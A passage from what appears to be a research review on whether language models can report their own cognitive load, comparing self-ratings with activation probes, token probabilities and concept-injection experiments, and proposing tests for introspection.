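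The probe's predictions also stayed roughly the same while Qwen worked through a problem, and fell only at the very end of its answer. This is what one would expect if the predictions reflected the problem itself, since predictions that tracked how the attempt was going should have changed more along the way.

The same study looked for the parts of the model that carry the difficulty signal. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Qwen's last layer, four heads pushed the probe's prediction toward "easy" and four others pushed it toward "hard". When the researchers weakened the "easy" heads and strengthened the "hard" ones, the predicted difficulty of the easiest problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. But they had chosen these heads for their effect on the probe, so the probe's prediction was almost certain to change.

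A stricter check used a new probe and problems that had not been used to choose the heads. In DeepSeek and Llama, the intervention meant to make problems seem easier lowered the predicted difficulty by more than changes to control heads did. In Qwen, it lowered the prediction by 0.14, while changes to random heads lowered it by 0.37. The opposite intervention did not raise Qwen's prediction. Qwen's behavior also changed inconsistently, with answers getting shorter after the intervention toward "hard" in one test and after the intervention toward "easy" in another. These results don't support the idea that Qwen uses a few heads to estimate how hard a problem is.

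### Predicting a model's own failures from the question

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, compared activations with self-reports more directly. They gave each question three times to two models that accept text and images, and called a question easy for a model if that model answered correctly every time. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether a question was easy from the model's last-layer activations, before the model had written anything. As a baseline, they asked the same model to judge how hard the question was. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

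| Questions | Qwen, activations | Qwen, asked | InternVL, activations | InternVL, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (images) | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| ScienceQA | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| MathVista (math with images) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| StrategyQA | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

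The models' own judgments were close to guessing, partly because Qwen called nearly every question easy. The activations were much more informative, so the information was present even though the judgments were poor.

The title's claim that the model "already knows" goes further than this. The network learned from hundreds of graded answers which activations go with failure, while the model had no such training before it gave its judgment. Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains the model itself to judge difficulty. That second method did little better than asking the model, but some of its AUROCs were well below 0.5, which suggests a problem with the training or the scoring.

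The network may partly be detecting which kinds of question the model is bad at, since MMBench mixes many kinds. On GSM8K, where the questions are much more alike, the AUROC was only 0.67. A text-only classifier trained on the same graded answers would show how much the activations add, but the study doesn't include one.

A network trained on one model's activations did no better than guessing when the researchers applied it to another model's. A probe rarely transfers directly between models, because the same position in the list of activations can represent different things in each. The result therefore doesn't show that different questions are hard for the two models.

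### A score for extraneous load

Difficulty probes estimate how hard the problem itself is. Gupta and colleagues used the matched prompts of CogLoadBench to develop the Extraneous Load Score, intended to measure load that comes from how a problem is presented. The model reads the prompt once, without answering, and a program computes 30 features from its activations. Five describe how large the activations are, 11 how concentrated or spread out they are, 12 how much they change from one layer to the next, and two how similar the activations for the final question are to those for the rest of the prompt.

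A small neural network then turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of prompts that contain the same problem. In one such pair, the prompt with its lines in order is labeled 0 and the prompt with its lines shuffled is labeled 1. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the five models and tested it on new problems. The table shows how well the score and several alternatives separated high-load prompts from low-load ones, measured by AUROC averaged across the models.

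| Source of load | Load score | Probe on all layers | Prompt length | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More problems in the prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 |
| Similar surrounding problems | 0.924 | 0.777 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| Side task | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.623 |
| Shuffled lines | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.606 |
| One element left to infer | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.487 | 0.545 |

The load score clearly beats prompt length and entropy for most kinds of load. An ordinary activation probe does about as well on three of the five kinds, so the 30 features help mainly with similar problems and missing elements. Entropy hardly responded to extra problems, but *Lost in the Noise* found that entropy rose steadily with the number of misleading passages. Entropy's response may depend on whether the added text points to a wrong answer.

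An AUROC near 1 here shows that activations differ when the presentation of a problem changes, but it falls far short of showing that the model is having trouble. The labels record how the researchers changed the prompt, not how accuracy changed. High load includes side tasks in which the model only has to remember three words, which barely affected average accuracy in math. It also includes similar surrounding problems in contextual reasoning, where they raised accuracy. A simple program could detect shuffled lines from the numbers at the start of each line.

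If activations contained one general signal of overload, a score trained on four kinds of load should detect the fifth. When each kind was left out of training in turn, the score detected extra problems well (AUROC 0.989) and shuffled lines fairly well (0.754), but it was close to guessing on similar problems (0.579), side tasks (0.458) and missing elements (0.470). The score could be adapted to most new kinds with few examples, and four example pairs raised the average from 0.650 to 0.850. Still, these results make it less likely that a model has a single internal state of overload that a general question such as "how overloaded are you?" could measure.

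Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the score responds to intrinsic load. They made math problems harder by stating the quantities as products, and analogies harder by using a less obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points in math and 56.6 in analogy. The score rose by only 6.1% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts in math, and fell by only 6.2% of that gap in analogy. These are averages over five models, so shifts in opposite directions could partly cancel out. A score that doesn't respond to intrinsic load can help explain why a prompt causes errors, but it would miss many errors.

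To relate the score to errors, the researchers fitted a second version to the drop in accuracy that each kind and level of load had caused. On new problems, this version was right 86.8% of the time about which of two load settings lowered accuracy more, compared with 70.6% for the original score. It predicts the average effect of a setting, but the researchers don't report how well it predicts which individual problems a model will fail.

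They then used this version to steer two Qwen models away from high load while the models answered questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The F1 score, which measures the answers' overlap with the correct text from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 0.42 points across 12 settings. Steering along random directions lowered it by 0.03. Only one of the 12 settings showed a gain of more than twice its standard error, but the average gain is about three standard errors if the settings are treated as independent. The effect is therefore probably real but very small. In the same kinds of task, adding irrelevant documents had lowered models' scores by 22 to 27 points.

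If researchers add a self-report question to CogLoadBench's prompts, they could also check whether the ratings follow the load score or the accuracy.

### Ratings and activations in the same conversations

Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* compares eight open models' numeric ratings of their own states with their activations in the same conversations. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the states are wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Focus is the closest of these to overload, but a model could be focused on a task that is too much for it, or distracted during an easy one.

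To build the focus probe, the researchers had each model answer about two dozen neutral questions twice, once told to be focused and once told to be distracted. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, after some rescaling. They built the other probes the same way. When they steered a model along a probe's direction, an outside model could tell which of two responses expressed more of the state 63 to 97% of the time. The probes therefore capture at least how each state shows in a model's writing, though the researchers acknowledge that they may capture nothing more.

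Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate one of its states from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 gave a rating of 7.6. This avoids most of the ties that make numeric ratings uninformative.

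The probes were read both over the model's last response before the question and at the token where its answer begins. With eight models and four states, there were 32 model-state pairs to compare.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant positive link between rating and probe | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variation in ratings explained by the probe in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% |

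These percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37, and they exclude pairs with no clear link. The ratings are therefore very weak evidence of the state that the probe measured before the models were asked for a rating. The probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus also fell on average from the first turn of the conversations to the last, while the models' ratings of all three rose.

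Asking the model about its feelings moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after the user's real next message. A neutral question about the length of the last response moved it just as much, so the shift doesn't come from asking about feelings in particular.

Martorell and Bianchi interpret this to mean that the question disturbs the state it asks about. Another possibility is that the activations at that point mostly reflect the model preparing to write a number, since both questions demand a single digit. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary responses, so the probes may not measure the same thing there. The model can also still use the earlier activations when it answers, although the researchers found no strong evidence that its ratings draw on them.

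The stronger link after the question has a similar weakness. As the researchers acknowledge, a model may have "happy" activations because it is about to write a high happiness rating. If this explains much of the link, even the 13.6% overstates how well the ratings reflect a separate state.

### Whether ratings are specific to the state and to the model

A rating of focus should follow the focus probe more closely than the probes for other states. After the question, a rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and choosing one of the four probes at random would give 8. By a measure that also counts the strength of the links, ratings followed their own probes slightly more closely than the others. But in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the wellbeing probe (0.77 against 0.10).

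The researchers also asked each model how focused, happy, interested or impulsive "the assistant" seemed, and then asked the same about the user. A model's rating of itself should agree closely with its rating of the assistant, since they are arguably the same thing, and less closely with its rating of the user. Agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 for the assistant and from 0.27 to 0.38 for the user. For focus, however, models' ratings of themselves agreed better with their ratings of the user (0.38) than with their ratings of the assistant (0.31).

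Some agreement between the ratings for self and user is reasonable, because a lively conversation may hold both parties' attention. But such a small difference suggests that the ratings largely reflect the mood of the conversation.

Larger models' ratings of themselves were more distinct from their ratings of the user, and their ratings of different states were less alike. But the link with the state before the question didn't improve with size. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's frontier models.

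### Steering the ratings

The steering results are more favorable to self-reports. When the researchers steered a model along the probe for the state it was rating, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs. The average difference between steering down and steering up was 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the state. The conversation stayed the same, so a model that inferred its rating only from the text should not have changed its answer.

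This is good evidence that activations along these directions influence the ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings are based on a particular state. In two small Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions, and only four of the eight probe effects were larger than every random effect. Steering toward "happy" could also make a high number more likely only because high numbers are associated with happy text.

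Researchers can influence a rating by pushing the model's activity along a direction, even when natural variation along that direction explains little of the rating in ordinary conversations. This is possible because a strong artificial push can affect an answer that normally depends on other things.

Ratings of difficulty or success may work differently from ratings of mood. *Don't Ask* cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model computes its stated confidence from information that it forms while answering and keeps until asked. A report on a finished attempt could therefore draw on what happened earlier, even if a mood rating doesn't. To test this for load, a researcher could train a probe on a model's own successes and failures, read the probe at the end of each attempt before asking anything, and check whether the model's effort rating agrees with it.

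### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token probabilities are simpler to compare with a model's reports because they need no trained probe. They are computed directly from the model's activations and show how strongly it favored the answer it gave. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and, as part of the study, compared token probabilities with stated confidence.

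In one task, people and 54 models answered French questions with two options and stated their confidence. The models were right less often than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%). Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an average AUROC of 0.573 against 0.714 for people. The AUROC of 47 models was below the human average.

The researchers then ran most of the models again and recorded the probability of each option. For the 41 models with enough usable data, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions, and did better in 39 of the 41. The researchers chose the cutoff for usable data after seeing the results. With 48 models included, the average for token probabilities was 0.705, still about as good as the human ratings.

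Hou and colleagues conclude that the models have information about whether their answers are correct, but that their stated confidence reflects it poorly. Their results support this for short factual questions. Part of the gap may come from the format, since a probability can take any value while many stated confidences are tied. But the two measures were only weakly related within a model (a median correlation of 0.16), and ties alone are unlikely to explain that. For long answers, the probability of a single token is a much weaker indicator of whether the whole answer is right.

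Larger models came closer to people in how well their stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.026 below the human average, but with so few models the true gap could be much larger or could favor the models. Small model size may therefore partly explain poor confidence reports.

Another task shows how much a report can depend on its format. Models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each judgment. Of the 54 models, 37 made the same bet every time. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was right 86.7% of the time but always bet one sweet. When the researchers labeled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Most of these bets reflected a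 preference for a letter, so they contained almost no information about the model's confidence.

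## What would show that a model is monitoring itself

A model's rating may match its activations even if the model only guessed the rating from the text, because the prompt shapes both. Researchers therefore need a standard for what else a report must do to show that the model monitors itself. They usually call this ability introspection, and some of their definitions are much stricter than others.

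### From a causal link to an advantage over outsiders

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so they treat the description as an imitation of human writers. But they accept a report about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a low temperature, Gemini cited the consistency of its responses and correctly concluded that the setting was low. This report meets their definition because the temperature had affected the text that Gemini based its answer on.

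An overload report could easily meet this standard. If a hard problem makes a model's written reasoning repeat the same steps without progress, and the model rereads it and writes that it is lost, the report is accurate and the difficulty caused it. But anyone else who read the reasoning could reach the same conclusion.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to the definition for this reason. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, they are right, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They repeated the sampling temperature experiment with four models, asking them to write either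 a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

To meet this stricter standard, a model's overload rating would have to predict that model's trouble better than a similar model could by reading the same problem and attempt. This is demanding for effort ratings, which lost most of their value once Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for an outside model's difficulty ratings.

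### What has to happen inside the model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report about its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have a metacognitive representation, which means it registers a fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a model whose activations someone has pushed toward the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become likely. The answer would be true, but the model wouldn't have recognized its own state before writing the word.

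Experiments could show that an overload report meets three of these criteria. The report is accurate if the model makes more errors when it reports more overload, and grounded if changing the model's load changes the report. It is internal if the model gives it without first writing out an attempt that it could reread. Metacognitive representation is harder to show, because activations that correlate with failure might only make the word "difficult" more likely.

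Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on internal states and not just on the input. The other is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation about another representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable without representing the alteration as an alteration. Similarly, a model might write "this is hard" whenever its token probabilities are spread out.

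Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order computation, but they describe some signs of it, such as a signal that responds to different kinds of abnormal processing and is used by the rest of the model. A signal that also made the model check its work would be a better candidate than one that only produced complaints. Whether an overload report contains information that outsiders lack depends only on privileged access, but second-order computation matters for the further claim that the model is aware of its own processing.

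### Models that predict their own behavior

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behavior to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this result alongside a negative one, in which models' statements about grammar matched their own token probabilities no better than those of other models, and describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

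A model could predict its own response by simulation, working out the answer it would give and then reading the requested property off that answer. Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access but not as second-order computation. A model could forecast overload the same way, by starting on the problem internally and not reaching an answer. The forecast would still be informative.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may also come from differences between the two models being compared. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that different training data could make one model better at predicting its own outputs without any introspection. According to Lindsey, the same research found that models are better at predicting similar models, with no further advantage when a model predicts itself. The fairest comparison is therefore between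 a model and a nearly identical copy.

Singh and colleagues regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 fictional people, each with random weights for five features of a product or service. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the model's reports of the weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The model couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because they were random. But it may have stored a fact about the preferences during training and retrieved it later, in which case it wasn't monitoring a decision as it happened.

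Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's reports about its preferences. Early in training, the model already made the right choices, but its reports barely matched them (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the reports. The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each added component contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns of contributions were more similar in the accurate reporters (0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08), which suggests that the accurate reporters' choices and reports draw on the same information. Researchers could likewise check whether the components that affect a model's errors also affect its effort ratings, although overload,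 unlike a lasting preference, can come and go within a single task.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed models' activations directly, with a kind of steering he calls concept injection. To get a direction for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

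At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it hadn't inferred the injection from its own words. Injection didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. These reports are good evidence of accuracy, grounding and internality, but most trials failed. The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injection.

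Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to a report on a finished attempt. He put an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended more often if he had injected the matching concept into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. A model's later statement about its response can therefore depend on activations from before that response.

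*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests something closer to overload, because random disruption doesn't introduce a topic. Dropout sets some of the activations to zero at random, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to them. The models were asked whether a perturbation had been applied. When none had been, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. However, a model could detect a perturbation without detecting that the task had become harder for it.

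### Predictable labels and false reports of injection

In a May 2026 paper, Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that had seemed to show that models can read their own activations. In these experiments, a model sees sentences labeled according to its activations and then predicts the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers predicted labels of this kind at least as well using only the stored representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. The original results therefore didn't require privileged access. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. This failure doesn't rule out introspection, since a model might be able to report a meaningful state such as high load but not an arbitrary direction in its activations.

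They also repeated concept injection with an added condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it into every response. Given a choice between "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials with an injection and in 48.5% of those with the obsessive prompt. Some of this confusion is reasonable, because the prompt does make the model represent the concept and neither answer describes what happened.

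The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" in 40% of trials with real injections and "prompt manipulation" in 38%. After the obsessive prompt, it answered "injection" in 17% of trials. So its answers depended somewhat on the source but were a poor guide to it. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

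### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong answers, which were unrelated to the injected concepts. In another experiment, putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand improved naming more than detection. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then mostly guess what it is.

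Some of the detections may not be real. At one layer and strength where the effect held up well, in 29% of trials Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the result.

If models have a general alarm of this kind, the question may determine what they report. A disturbed model reports an injected thought when asked about injected thoughts, and it might report overload if asked about overload. Its reports could still predict errors, but they would not show that the model had detected high load in particular.

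### The parts of the model that produce a report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) traced how such a report arises in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the position from text it had already written. The models gave the right position 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing.

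The researchers found two groups of attention heads that affect the model's answer. The gate heads, 32 in each model, influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. When the researchers gave the gate heads their values from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads carried information about the position. When they gave the two groups values from injections at different positions, the answer matched the router heads' position in about 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3 to 5%.

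This identifies an internal cause of injection reports, which earlier studies of behavior alone could not do. Zou and colleagues see the gate as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model doesn't translate the injection directly into an answer. That seems right, but Singh and colleagues could reply that a gate may respond to a simple cue without representing anything about the model's own processing.

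Zou and colleagues also argue against a general alarm. When they injected random directions of the same size, the models reported a position no more often than with no injection. But this comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers chose the 300 concepts that the models located best and set the layer and strength to suit concept injections. They did not select the random directions in a similar way.

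Another model did much better with random directions. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences, using concepts in half the trials and random directions in the other half. At the best setting, OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, so even if it got every concept trial right, it must have got at least 79% of the random ones right. This task is easier than Zou and colleagues' because the model had to name a sentence and couldn't answer "none".

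Rubin and colleagues also trained an activation probe to find the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model's answers were at chance. Even before training, when the weights were random, it was right 37.2% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model that reports one may not be able to report subtler things about its processing. Natural overload may leave a much weaker trace.

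### When the source of a rating doesn't matter

On a functional view, people can use the ratings before any of this is settled. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a person has time to check 200. Checking 200 at random would find about 40 errors. If 45% of the 200 answers with the highest effort ratings are wrong, checking those would find 90. The benefit is the same whether the ratings come from monitoring, the length of the prompt or the user's complaints about the task.

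Ratings that predict errors are enough for deciding when to check an answer, run a task again or hand it to a person. The developer only has to measure how well they predict errors on the tasks in question, and whether a simpler method would do as well. But ratings that come from surface cues or echoes can stop predicting errors when the tasks or prompts change, so developers who don't know where a rating comes from should test it again after any such change.

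A report that predicts errors may still be wrong about the model itself. If a model writes that it failed because it lost track of the variables, the failure doesn't confirm that explanation. Similarly, a model's statement that it is overwhelmed could predict errors very well and still only repeat language from its training data, so its accuracy is no evidence of distress. Even proof of monitoring would show only that the model can report its load, not that it feels anything. Comșa and Shanahan presume that the temperature report involved no conscious experience, and Lindsey does not try to settle whether models have any. A model that fails every test of its reports could also have internal states that it cannot put into words.

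### A decisive test for overload reports

No study seems to have tested overload reports against all these objections, but a researcher could do it with an open model and existing methods. The model would solve short problems and give one-word answers, without written reasoning. A program would replace each answer with the words "answer recorded", so the visible text would contain no sign of how the attempt went. It would then ask the model to rate how demanding the problem was, from 1 to 10.

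*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a similar precaution. Four models repeated a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations, and they showed no reliable control over it. Controlling a state is harder than reporting it, so this result doesn't show that an overload report would fail.

One test varies how demanding a problem is for a model while keeping the text the same. The researcher makes two copies of the model and teaches each one the rules of a different invented code. Both copies see the symbols of both codes equally often, so neither can judge difficulty by how familiar the symbols are. A problem in the first code is then easy for one copy and hard for the other. If the copies monitor their load, each should rate problems in the code it hasn't learned as more demanding. If the ratings come from surface cues, or from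 echoing or imitating how people talk, both copies should give the same ratings. A copy could also pass by retrieving a stored fact about which code it knows, so passing isn't enough to show self-monitoring.

**Internal load.** While a copy works on problems in the code it knows, the researcher adds enough noise to its activations to lower its accuracy, for example from 90% to 60%. The noise stops before the rating question, so it can't disturb the rating directly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites earlier work in which models still reported an injection after this kind of delay. In a control condition, the researcher makes an equally large change to the activations that doesn't affect accuracy. A copy that monitors itself should give higher ratings only after the change that lowers accuracy, while one that reacts to any disturbance should give higher ratings after both. Ratings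 that depend only on the text, or on a stored fact about the code, shouldn't change in either condition.

A model needs to pass both of these tests. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activity of single neurons. The reports matched the natural values well. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, the reports often didn't change to match, because the models had learned to use other signals that usually accompanied the neuron's activity. Also training the models on replaced values fixed most of the problem. An effort rating could likewise track load on ordinary problems without depending on it. If ratings instead responded to noise but not to natural load, that would suggest the model detects only unusual disturbances.

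In a **matched-prompt test**, the researcher leaves the activations alone and adds a sentence calling the problem overwhelming. The sentence should shift an activation probe for load about as much as the harmful noise did, without lowering accuracy. If the model monitors its load, its rating after the attempt should stay close to its rating with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the model is echoing the prompt, or imitating a person who has been told that a task is overwhelming, the rating should rise. A rating based on surface cues should rise only if the sentence makes the problem look harder. A general alarm might also respond to the sentence, as it may have responded to Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompt.

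A model that monitors itself should give specific reports. To test this, the researcher asks, in separate copies of the conversation, how demanding, how strange and how unpleasant the problem was, and whether the model felt as though it had hands. Some trials inject the noise that harms accuracy, and others inject an unrelated concept, such as bread, at a strength that doesn't affect accuracy. If the model is monitoring itself, the noise should raise the demand ratings more than the others, and the bread concept should not raise the demand ratings. If the model has only a general alarm, either injection should raise several ratings together. The remaining explanations predict no difference between noise and bread, because the text is the same in both.

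The last step tests whether a model's rating of itself helps outside raters predict its errors on ordinary problems from a single field, without noise or injection. The outside raters include a text-only classifier, a stronger model and a nearly identical copy of the model with different training. To meet Song and colleagues' standard, they should have at least as much computation as the model uses for its own rating. If that rating comes from monitoring, adding it should improve the outside raters' predictions of errors on new problems. A general alarm could also improve them if natural difficulty sets it off. A rating based on surface cues, echoes or imitation should add nothing once the outside raters have made good use of the text.

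The table shows how each explanation predicts the model's rating will change. The last row shows what the rating adds to the outsiders' predictions.

| Step | Monitoring of load | General alarm | Surface cues | Echo | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden load | Higher for the code the copy hasn't learned | Higher if difficulty sets it off | Same for both copies | Same for both copies | Same for both copies |
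| Internal load | Higher after the harmful change only | Higher after both changes | No change | No change | No change |
| Matched prompt | Little or no change | May rise | Rises if the task looks harder | Rises | Rises |
| Specific report | Noise raises mainly demand | Several ratings rise together | Noise and bread give the same ratings | Noise and bread give the same ratings | Noise and bread give the same ratings |
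| Outside raters | Adds information | May add information | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

A model that passed every step would have privileged access to its load, and its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal. To look for second-order computation, a researcher would then need to find the components that produce the rating, as Zou and colleagues did for injections, and test whether the same signal also makes the model check its work. If a model passed every step except the last, its ratings would come from real monitoring, but a user who already had good outside raters would gain nothing by asking for them.
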